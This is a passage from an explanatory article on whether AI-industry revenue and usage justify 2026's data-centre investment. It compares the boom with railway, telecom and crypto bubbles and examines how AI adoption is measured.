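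Headlines also included a much larger figure, Anthropic's net loss, which was $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a lender pays $100 for a note and the shares it can claim rise in value to $300, the company owes something worth $300 and records a $200 loss, even though it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's losses on these notes were large because investors had come to value the company more highly, so they are not evidence that it sells AI at a loss.

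OpenAI's latest figures are weaker. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to Forlini's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources. The report attributed this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But two months is a short time, and OpenAI's growth has slowed before: revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter, then almost 50% in the third. Some customers may also have moved to competitors such as Google, whose newest model has been gaining users. In that case, the plateau would reflect competition more than weak demand for AI.

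### Losses per dollar of revenue

Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and the economist Ryan Cummings think that AI is in a financial bubble, partly because of the labs' losses. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), they argue that these losses are much larger than those of Amazon and Uber, which optimists often cite as companies that also lost money for years. In 2025, Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60. Both figures are more than double Uber's in 2016 and, by Bernstein and Cummings's calculation, more than five times Amazon's in 1999. OpenAI lost about three-quarters as much in 2025 alone as Uber did in eight years.

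The comparison was fair for 2025, but Anthropic's losses have since shrunk greatly relative to its revenue. Over the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar. Booking revenue gross makes that ratio look slightly better, but it cannot explain a fall from $1.76. OpenAI's adjusted loss per dollar of revenue also fell, from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, although its total adjusted loss grew. Landymore puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion, presumably before adjustments, which would be $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

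It also matters why a company loses money. Pets.com lost money on the goods it sold, so more sales meant larger losses. An AI developer can make money on each answer its model produces and still lose money overall because it is training the next model. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated before the filing that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter, meaning that each dollar of sales cost about 56 cents to deliver. Sceptics can fairly respond that training is a regular cost of doing business, because a lab that stopped would soon lose its customers to better models. That objection applies to OpenAI's accounts more than to Anthropic's, since Anthropic nearly broke even with its research costs included.

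Bernstein and Cummings also doubt that the labs can keep large profits when much cheaper open models are available. They may be right, but lower profits would hurt shareholders rather than customers. They expect AI to produce trillions of dollars of profit for somebody eventually, but not as soon as investors are counting on.

### Circular deals in the AI boom

The International Monetary Fund reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023 for its October 2026 Global Financial Stability Report. The deals combined about $300 billion of equity in AI firms with $650 billion of debt, and in exchange the AI firms committed to $1.4 trillion of future purchases (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). Even if the AI firms spent all of that financing on the promised purchases, they would need another $450 billion from customers or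 new investors.

In the report, the IMF called the danger "wrong-way risk" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). An investor that is also a supplier loses twice if its customer gets into trouble, because its stake falls in value just when its expected sales disappear. Lucent had the same problem with Winstar. Stan also reports that the AI firms hold only about $320 billion of the debt. A handful of them account for most of the financing and purchase promises, so the trouble would not have to be widespread to matter. In April 2026, the IMF still thought the effect on financial stability was modest, but by October it counted a fall in AI shares and debt among the three main risks to markets.

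Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, focuses on how much of its revenue comes from a few customers. In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), he reports that Microsoft's AI revenue was around $34 billion in its 2026 financial year and that $24.1 billion of it, or 71%, came from OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also account for more than $1 trillion of the orders that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have yet to fulfil.

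Zitron's figures are more striking when compared with OpenAI's own accounts. In the quarter to September, Microsoft received about $10 billion from OpenAI, roughly equal to OpenAI's entire revenue. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $21 billion, so customers covered roughly half of them and investors ultimately had to cover the rest. As a rough guide, only half of what Microsoft earned from OpenAI that quarter came from people and businesses buying AI.

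Adding up every company's "AI revenue" would therefore count many dollars more than once. You and Bye cite the research newsletter Exponential View, which tried to remove the duplication and estimated the whole generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. If that estimate is right, there is a great deal of demand from paying customers outside the circle, which Winstar and its competitors never had. Some of the money may still come from AI start-ups that are spending their investors' capital, as Yahoo!'s advertisers did, and that revenue would be the first to disappear if investors stopped funding them.

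Profits can be circular too. Amazon, which sells computing power to Anthropic, raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a company filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. No customer paid Amazon that money, and a fall in Anthropic's share price could reverse the gain. A debt guarantee from Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, closely resembles Lucent's loans. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt of a company set up to buy those chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe the lenders for chips it had already been paid to supply.

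Anthropic could now cover most of its current costs from sales, although its commitments to buy computing power are far larger than its present revenue. OpenAI depends much more on investors. According to reports and a source cited by Forlini, it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that pace, the money would last just under three years. In March 2000, the financial weekly *Barron's* compared internet companies' cash with their spending in the same way and warned that many would soon run out. OpenAI has more time before its cash runs out than they did, but it has struggled to complete its latest $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the price.

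## Investment compared with the revenue needed to repay it

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the three months to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That was almost eight times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the same quarter. One quarter's revenue does not have to cover one quarter's capital spending, because a data centre earns money for years after its owner has paid for it. A more useful comparison is between what a data centre must earn each year to repay its cost and what customers are likely to spend.

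### What a data centre has to earn

Running costs such as electricity, staff and repairs come out of revenue first. What is left has to replace the equipment as it wears out or becomes outdated, and give investors a return:

yearly revenue needed = (depreciation + required return on capital) ÷ share of revenue left after running costs

Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the years of use. Wang and Chen give an equivalent condition that counts running costs separately.

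Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. In round numbers, suppose a company spends $28 billion on chips and related equipment and $12 billion on buildings and power supply that last 20 years. If the chips last five years, annual depreciation is $5.6 billion on the equipment and $0.6 billion on the rest. The 10% annual return that investors require adds $4 billion, for a total of $10.2 billion. If running costs take 40% of revenue, the campus needs $10.2 billion ÷ 0.6, or $17 billion, of revenue a year.

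| Chip life | Yearly depreciation | Required return | Revenue needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $9.9bn | $4.0bn | $23.2bn |
| 4 years | $7.6bn | $4.0bn | $19.3bn |
| 5 years | $6.2bn | $4.0bn | $17.0bn |
| 6 years | $5.3bn | $4.0bn | $15.4bn |

If chips last three years instead of six, the revenue needed rises by half. The formula slightly overstates that revenue because it includes a return on the full $40 billion even after the owner has recovered part of it. Treating the cost like a mortgage lowers the five-year figure to about $15 billion, but makes chip life matter even more. Idle capacity also reduces the return, from 10% to about 5% if customers use only 80% of the campus and running costs fall in proportion.

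Technology companies generally expect chips to earn revenue for five or six years, according to Bernstein and Cummings's *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026). Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View (2025), thinks a chip can handle the most demanding work, such as training new models, for perhaps three years before moving to lighter tasks. The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 crash, has accused companies including Oracle and Meta of overstating how long their chips stay useful. As reported in Nolan's *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs* (2025), he thinks this could inflate the industry's profits by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

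Azhar has since pointed out that owners still run Nvidia chips from 2020. That is good evidence that a chip can work for six years, but those chips aged during a shortage. If supply caught up with demand, owners might have to rent out old chips for little more than the cost of the electricity.

Azhar and Van Nieuwerburgh also disagree about how much of the money goes on chips. Azhar put short-lived equipment at about a third of capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. With that mix, the campus in the example would need only about $13 billion a year. But his figure covers everything the companies build, while Van Nieuwerburgh's is for a campus designed for AI. Van Nieuwerburgh's higher figure is therefore probably the better guide to new AI investment.

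### Railways and fibre-optic cable

In the early 1840s, some of Britain's leading railways paid dividends of about 10% a year, and promoters proposed hundreds of new lines. Investors in a new line paid a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments during construction. Share prices peaked in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, at nearly 7% of Britain's GDP, so many investors had to keep paying for shares whose price had already collapsed.

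By 1850, British railway companies had raised about £240 million and were collecting about £13 million a year. Running costs took a little under half of that, which left a return of roughly 3%, before any allowance for wear. To earn the 10% that had attracted investors, the railways would have needed more than three times as much revenue. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors could have foreseen this, because reliable figures already showed that demand was too low to produce the profits they expected. The economist Paul Krugman notes that the plunge in capital spending pushed Britain into a nasty recession. The trains kept running, and the network was about three times as long as it had been in 1843.

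US telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion in the five years after 1996, mostly with borrowed money. Executives and officials often repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 25,000 in four years. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that traffic was doubling about once a year, which multiplies it by 16 over the same period. Better optical equipment also let each strand of fibre carry far more data, so carriers needed fewer strands for the same traffic.

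Azhar estimates that 70 million miles of surplus fibre lay unused. Commonly quoted estimates from the years after the crash put the share of fibre in use at about 3% to 15%. Traffic had grown enormously, but the carriers had built for more than a thousand times that growth. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million. WorldCom, a larger carrier, failed in July 2002.

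Fibre and railway track could remain usable while their owners waited for customers. Some fibre from the 1990s still carries traffic, and buyers who picked it up cheaply had decades to fill it. AI chips have a much shorter useful life. Bernstein and Cummings point out that electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%. If businesses took that long to adopt AI, the chips of 2026 would be scrap long before most of the demand arrived.

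### Azhar's five gauges

Azhar proposed a dashboard in September 2025 to compare AI with earlier booms. He defines a bubble as share values halving and staying down for at least five years, along with a similar fall in investment.

| Gauge | Measure | Warning level | Earlier booms | AI in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | Investment as a share of US GDP | Amber above 1%, red above 2% | US railways 4%, telecoms 1% | 0.9% |
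| Industry strain | Investment divided by revenue | No figure given | US railways 2, telecoms just under 4 | 6 |
| Revenue growth | Time for revenue to double | No figure given | US railways 3 years, telecoms over 4 | About 1 year |
| Valuation heat | Share prices divided by yearly earnings | 50 to 60 | Nasdaq in the dot-com boom 72, US railways 20 | Nasdaq 32 |
| Funding quality | A judgement about who is lending and on what terms | Companies' own cash covers under 25% of investment | Railway debt at 46% of assets | Own cash covers about half of planned investment |

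Each gauge would have missed at least one earlier crash. Before the US railway crash of 1873, investment was only twice revenue and share valuations were modest. Telecoms investment was near 1% of GDP, which barely counts as a warning. Azhar therefore looks at all five gauges together, but his threshold for a bubble has changed. In 2025 he wrote that two red gauges meant a bubble. Two months later, according to Nolan, two meant caution and three meant a bubble. Azhar had identified only two red gauges for each of the telecoms and dot-com crashes, so both would have counted only as cases for caution under the later rule.

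Azhar's measure of industry strain turned red in November 2025, partly because he switched from forecasts to figures for the previous 12 months. The ratio then fell from 6.1 to 4.7 in five months, and he expected it to drop below 3 by the second quarter of 2026. Even 4.7 was higher than the telecoms peak, so his case that AI is not a bubble depended more on the ratio falling than on its level.

A rough update supports Azhar's prediction that investment would fall relative to revenue. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count spent about $172 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $690 billion at a yearly rate. In June, Azhar's newsletter estimated the industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year, which puts investment at 3.9 times revenue. In the third quarter, the four companies' spending rose 22%, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 48%. If the rest of the industry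 grew as fast as those two, the ratio was a little above 3 by September. Azhar was too optimistic about the timing, although he counts investment somewhat differently.

The payback formula gives a better standard than the telecoms peak. Suppose an industry builds campuses like the one above and raises its spending by 84% a year, as the four companies did in the year to September. Each campus starts to earn a year after its owner pays for it. Even if every campus paid back in full, investment would be about twice revenue (between about 1.7 and 2.2 times, depending on chip life), because most of the spending is too recent to have earned anything. A ratio of 3 would mean that revenue was about a third below the level needed for full payback.

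The gauge of economic strain has also moved towards red. *Portents Of Doom* (2026) puts US GDP at nearly $32 trillion in early 2026. If 70% of the four companies' spending goes to the United States, as Azhar assumes for data centres generally, their US spending at the third-quarter pace equals about 1.8% of GDP. That figure includes some spending unrelated to AI, but it leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and many others.

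Van Nieuwerburgh projects a much higher average of 3.6% a year for 2025 to 2032. Railway investment averaged about 2.5% over the 1870s and 1880s, according to the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed in Fortune (2026). A chart in Peck's *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (2026) also shows AI far ahead of railways, canals and electrification. But Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that companies will finish 183 gigawatts of US data centres by 2032, while the figures for railways and canals measure actual spending.

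### Cash, debt and commitments in 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. He expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026 and to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. The table uses Fitzgerald's figures for planned spending and takes cash flow and cloud growth from 王's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经.

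| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | −$33.5bn | 39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170bn | +$18.6bn | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn | no comparable cloud business |

Negative free cash flow is normal for a company in the middle of a large construction project, and not all of it is due to AI. Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion EU fine. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026). But the rating agency S&P Global expects the six largest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until about 2029.

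Companies are filling the gap with bonds, leases, joint ventures and private loans. Often a separate company borrows to build a data centre and a hyperscaler rents it. This makes the hyperscaler's own debt look low, Van Nieuwerburgh explains, but lenders still depend on its rent and on the future value of the equipment. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in 2026 that a sharp fall in AI investment could cause a credit crunch because debt funds a growing share of it, according to Blakeley's *This is what a bubble looks like* (2026).

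Smaller companies already pay far more to borrow. CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt because its customers have good credit ratings, but investors now want 15% to 16% on its ordinary bonds, according to Rike and Buchanan's *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (2026). In the campus example, the owner needs $15 billion of revenue a year if the required return is 7%, and just over $20 billion if it is 15%. A company that borrows at the higher rate could lose money renting out the same chips at the same price as a profitable competitor.

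The frontier labs have promised to pay for much of this capacity. In September 2026, Anthropic's IPO filing showed a computing bill of $518 billion, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). The November version listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations that run to 2045, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

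Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments depends more on when they fall due than on their total. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its current spending on computing at almost $40 billion a year. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by more than half to cover that average, before staff and other costs. It grew by almost that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the commitments are plausible if growth continues for another year or two, but dangerous if it stops.

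### How much revenue AI needs by 2030

Bernstein and Cummings used a discounted cash flow model to estimate how much future revenue would repay each year's investment by the hyperscalers, allowing for the cost of capital. Six companies (the five above and SpaceX) have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion of AI revenue. To break even, they need $2.4 trillion in revenue over the next six years. To earn the same return as on their existing businesses, they need $3.8 trillion. That is $400 billion to $630 billion a year for equipment they have already bought.

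The totals are much larger if the companies spend as much as forecasters expect. Bernstein and Cummings put the six companies' investment at $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would require at least $13.1 trillion of AI revenue over ten years. That is about as much as these companies earned from all their businesses in the past decade. Bernstein and Cummings later compared their results with other analysts' and found that most estimates of the extra revenue AI would need by 2030 fell between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion a year, five to six times the present level.

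"Five to six times" implies that AI revenue is already almost $500 billion a year, which is a very generous count. Even then, revenue would have to grow by 50% to 57% a year for four years. From the $175 billion estimate for June 2026, it would have to grow 14 to 17 times over the same period, roughly doubling every year. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently grown faster than either rate, but doubling $10 billion of sales is far easier than doubling $1 trillion.

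Agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the analysts all start from similar forecasts of capital spending. Goldman Sachs, for example, derives its baseline from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales and does not try to predict demand for AI. In that baseline, annual AI investment grows from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion. If customers spend less than companies hope, the companies can cancel later projects, which would also reduce the revenue they need in 2030. However, they have already spent $1.2 trillion and cannot cancel the contracts they have signed.

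### The case that the investment will pay off

Customers are buying computing power about as fast as companies can supply it. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter of 2026 because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. It had $677 billion in signed contracts left to fulfil, 73% more than a year earlier. *The AI Capex Cycle* (2026), a report by the investment firm Bessemer Trust, argues that strong demand, customer commitments and healthy balance sheets separate this boom from many earlier ones.

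The cloud companies' results support part of that argument. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud businesses together brought in about $39 billion more revenue in the third quarter than a year before, an increase of $157 billion at a yearly rate. Applying the campus example to the $400 billion that the five largest companies invested in 2025, they would need about $170 billion a year in additional revenue. The two figures are close, although some of the cloud growth has nothing to do with AI and some of the investment supports other businesses. Meta, for instance, uses AI mainly to make its advertising more effective, and that benefit doesn't appear in any cloud company's revenue.

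Amazon's and Google's cloud divisions also earned operating profits of 39% and 36% of revenue, after depreciation. Their existing equipment is therefore comfortably profitable if the chips last as long as the companies assume in their accounts. The $800 billion of investment in 2026 will be harder to recoup. By the same arithmetic, it requires another $340 billion of revenue a year, and much of the equipment has only just begun to depreciate.

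A shortage can also exaggerate demand. Wang and Chen warn that customers may order twice as much as they need when supplies are short, then cancel orders once supplies are available. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues in Fortune (2026) that investors currently fund AI suppliers' profits by covering the losses of the companies that buy from them. Microsoft's signed contracts include large orders from OpenAI, which still depends on investors to cover about half its costs.

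The largest spenders' profits from other businesses make them much safer than the telecoms companies of 2000, but do not make the data centres a better investment. Alphabet and Microsoft could absorb the loss of a failed data centre with their profits from advertising and software, but CoreWeave could not, and neither could a lender whose only security was the building and its five-year-old chips.

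## Counting real use

A data centre earns nothing while its chips sit idle, so the case for all this construction depends on how many people use AI and how heavily. Use is also evidence of whether the technology works, since most people soon drop a product that doesn't. But companies choose which user numbers to publish, and most of these numbers are easy to inflate.

### What each measure counts

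The table starts with token counts, the measure that is easiest to inflate. Tokens are the chunks of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a language model reads and writes.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can grow without more real use |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users | Accounts ever opened | One person opens many accounts, and old accounts stay on the books |
| Transactions | Recorded sales or transfers | Someone trades with themselves and pays only the fees |
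| Traffic or tokens | Data carried or text processed | Programs send more data, or models write longer answers |
| Weekly users | Accounts active in a week | The company gives the product away or builds it into an app people already open |
| Share of firms | Firms that report using it in a survey | The surveyor broadens the question |
| Paying customers | People or firms that paid in a given month | The company sells at a discount |
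| Retained customers | The share of an earlier group that still pays | The company sells below cost for years |

The exact order is debatable, but costs differ greatly between the top and the bottom. A short program can open a million accounts for almost nothing, while keeping a million customers by losing $10 a month on each costs $120 million a year.

### Cryptocurrency: trading and use

People can trade a cryptocurrency in enormous quantities without using it for anything. One way to tell trading from use is to ask whether buyers would still want the product if its price could never change. A passenger would still want a train ticket, but someone who buys bitcoin only to sell it for more would have no reason to buy it.

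Wash trades can make trading volume look higher than it really is. In a wash trade, someone sells an asset to themselves or an accomplice, so the records show a sale although ownership hasn't really changed. Cryptocurrency exchanges have a reason to allow wash trading or do it themselves, because traders prefer busy exchanges.

In *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021), the economist Lin William Cong and his co-authors estimated that more than 70% of the trading volume on unregulated crypto exchanges was fake. People tend to trade round amounts, such as 0.5 or 10 coins, more often than programs that generate fake trades do. They used regulated exchanges to estimate the ratio of uneven to round trades among honest customers. Suppose honest customers trade $2 in uneven amounts for every $1 in round amounts. If an unregulated exchange reports $100 million of round trades and $800 million of uneven ones,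 honest trading accounts for only $200 million of the uneven trades. The other $600 million, two-thirds of the exchange's total volume, is probably fake.

That estimate is too high if real customers of unregulated exchanges trade differently, perhaps because more of them use trading software. A second test avoids this problem. In many collections of real-world numbers, the chance that a number begins with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), a pattern known as Benford's law. About 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Cong and his co-authors argue that genuine trades should fit this pattern whatever strategies the traders use. By this test, 16.3% of the volume on unregulated exchanges was fabricated. They treat that as a minimum, because fake trades can also fit the pattern. The two estimates, 16% and over 70%, are far apart, but even the lower one means that about one dollar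 in six of the reported volume was fake.

The amount of wash trading also depends on what traders gain from it. *NFT Bubbles* (2023) examined trading in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that usually refer to an image. Wash trades made up about 2% of volume on OpenSea, a leading marketplace, but a much larger share on others. Some of OpenSea's competitors rewarded customers for trading, so a wash trade could earn more than it cost in fees.

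Two other popular measures have similar faults. Active addresses are the accounts that sent or received coins in a given period. One person can create thousands of them for free, while an exchange can hold coins for many customers at a single address, so the count can be too high or too low. Value locked is the dollar value of the coins that people have deposited in automated lending and trading programs. Someone who deposits $100 of a coin, borrows $70 against it and deposits that as well can add $170 to the total with $100 of their own. If the coin's price then doubles, value locked rises by another $100 even though nobody has deposited anything more.

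Payments for goods and services are better evidence, and El Salvador provided an unusually good test. It made bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and gave $30 of it to citizens who downloaded the government's payment app. The economists Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households and found that most people who downloaded the app stopped using it after spending the bonus, so a count of downloads would have made the project look more successful than it was.

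People mostly downloaded cryptocurrency apps when prices were high. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) examined data on these apps from 95 countries for 2015 to 2022. Bloomberg News' *Vast Majority of Retail Investors in Bitcoin Lost Money, BIS Says* (2022) reported that most downloads happened when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, and that about three-quarters of users had probably lost money on it. If each user had bought $100 of bitcoin in the month they installed the app and every month afterwards, 81% would have lost money. BIS also found that large investors sold and small ones bought after the exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

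The 81% figure is based on an assumed pattern of buying, not on customers' accounts. Bitcoin also later rose to new records, so people who held on could have recovered their losses, but any gains would still have come from the rise in price. A user count that rises because the price has risen is not independent evidence that the price is justified.

Stablecoins, which are designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, are the main exception. People usually hold them to use them rather than to profit from a rising price. They often use them to trade other cryptocurrencies, but some businesses pay foreign suppliers with them, and some workers send money home with them. McKinsey and the data company Artemis estimated that payments like these were running at about $390 billion a year at the end of 2025, more than double the year before. These payments are real use, but they were only about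 1% of the roughly $35 trillion of stablecoin transfers recorded on blockchains, the public ledgers on which these coins move. They were also about 0.02% of all payments worldwide.

### The internet traffic myth

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days was more believable than faked trading because it had once been roughly true. Traffic on the main US networks grew about a hundredfold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, doubling every three or four months. Growth then returned to its earlier pace of about one doubling a year, and traffic rose 13- to 23-fold over the next four years. Odlyzko's 2010 summary of engineers' recollections links the 100-day claim to executives at UUNet, an internet carrier owned by WorldCom.

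Few people could check the claim, because the US government had shut down its public backbone network in 1995 and private carriers kept their traffic figures secret. But Coffman and Odlyzko published their much lower estimate in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), 17 months before the Nasdaq peaked. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, still wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999, as Odlyzko notes in *Internet growth*.

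Simple arithmetic would also have exposed the error. Traffic that doubles every 90 days grows about 16-million-fold in six years. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, compared that growth with what users could download. Even 500 million users would each have had to receive about 1.5 megabits a second, day and night. Most people at the time went online for about an hour a day, through modems that carried less than a fiftieth of that rate.

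Real use was growing extraordinarily fast, but exaggerating its growth rate still did a lot of harm because errors in a growth rate compound. If traffic doubles every year, a carrier that overestimates its present traffic by 50% has to wait about seven months for its spare capacity to fill. A carrier that spends four years building for traffic to double every 100 days has to wait more than ten years after those four years. Coffman and Odlyzko say in *Growth of the Internet* that belief in faster growth helped drive investment in telecoms, including the surplus fibre, and that the crash came when investors saw how far capacity exceeded traffic.

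### How many people use AI

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 900 million in February 2026, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported the billion mark at the end of July. The number of users kept growing through the autumn while AI shares fell, which makes it much better evidence than downloads of bitcoin apps.

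News reports often compare this growth with Facebook's. Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced a billion users in October 2012, about eight and a half years later. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives that figure, but BNN Bloomberg's report gives six years. Facebook counted people who visited at least once a month, which is a lower bar than a weekly visit. On the other hand, far fewer people had internet access then.

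More than 100 million people, about one in twelve ChatGPT users, pay for it. OpenAI reported 50 million subscribers in February, but that figure covered only consumer plans and the new one also includes business plans, so the number of subscribers may not have doubled. The user count is evidence that the rest find ChatGPT worth their time, but not that they would pay for it.

Bundling makes it harder to compare ChatGPT with its competitors. Meta said in May 2025 that its assistant had a billion monthly users, but Meta had built it into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Google said two months later that more than 2 billion people a month used AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results, but many of those people had only searched for something. ChatGPT's users mostly have to open it on purpose, so a weekly user of ChatGPT is stronger evidence of demand.

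### Why business surveys disagree

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the official figures. This is slightly faster than businesses had predicted. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys between December and May, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months.

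The wording of the survey question strongly affects how much AI use is reported. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked companies about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions", and the share of manufacturers reporting AI use more than doubled. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart from September 2025, based on the old question, that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies. Under the new question, the share of companies with at least 250 employees that reported using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. The bureau changed the wording again in October, after an executive order required it to call AI "Super Intelligence", but this hardly changed the results.

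Other estimates are much higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's survey with surveys of workers and of executives. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payments made by customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) includes a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

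| Who is counted | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| US workers who use generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Ramp's business customers that paid for AI that month | October 2026 | 57% | Kharazian |
| US workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| McKinsey's respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

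Nearly all these figures could be right at once. In an economy of ten companies and 1,000 workers, nine companies might have ten workers each and not use AI, while the tenth has 910 workers, of whom 400 use it. Then 10% of companies use AI, 40% of workers use it, and 91% of workers have an employer that uses it. The US economy is similarly lopsided, since 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with at least 250 employ over half the workforce.

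Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the main reason the surveys disagree, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, suggests they explain less of the gap. Weighting firms by number of employees raised the share using AI from 18% to 32%, still far below the 78% from the survey of executives. The rest of the gap must have other causes. The executives may have counted minor or experimental uses, and they may feel pressure to report that their companies are keeping up. In the official survey, about a tenth of respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI.

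Ramp's figure covers only companies that chose to become its customers, and these are probably younger and more interested in technology than the average business. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, says "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September, but that appears to be Ramp's figure for its own customers. Payment records also miss companies that use only free tools, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses. The Census Bureau's 25% is the best estimate for US businesses as a whole, while Ramp's data are more useful for tracking how much its customers spend.

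### How heavily people use AI

Most of these figures count someone who tries AI once in two weeks the same as someone who relies on it all day. In the survey of workers, 41% used generative AI in their jobs, 35% had used it in the previous week and only 12% had used it every day. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI but that the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Usage figures don't show whether AI makes firms more productive.

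Retention is harder to judge from public data. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* calls a business an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, and a user only if it is paying now, so the number of adopters could never fall, even if every business cancelled. Ramp counts a business only in months when it pays, so the one-point rise in its October figure means more of its customers started or resumed paying than stopped. For individuals, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more tasks over time. That is encouraging, but average use can also rise because casual users leave. The share of each month's new users who are still active a year later would be stronger evidence.

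Spending is uneven. The median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, less than one basic subscription usually costs. Businesses in the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200 per employee, 625 times as much. Kharazian finds that this top 1% provides 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. Most of these heavy spenders are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer service's share has grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, which is the best sign in these data that heavy use is spreading beyond programming.

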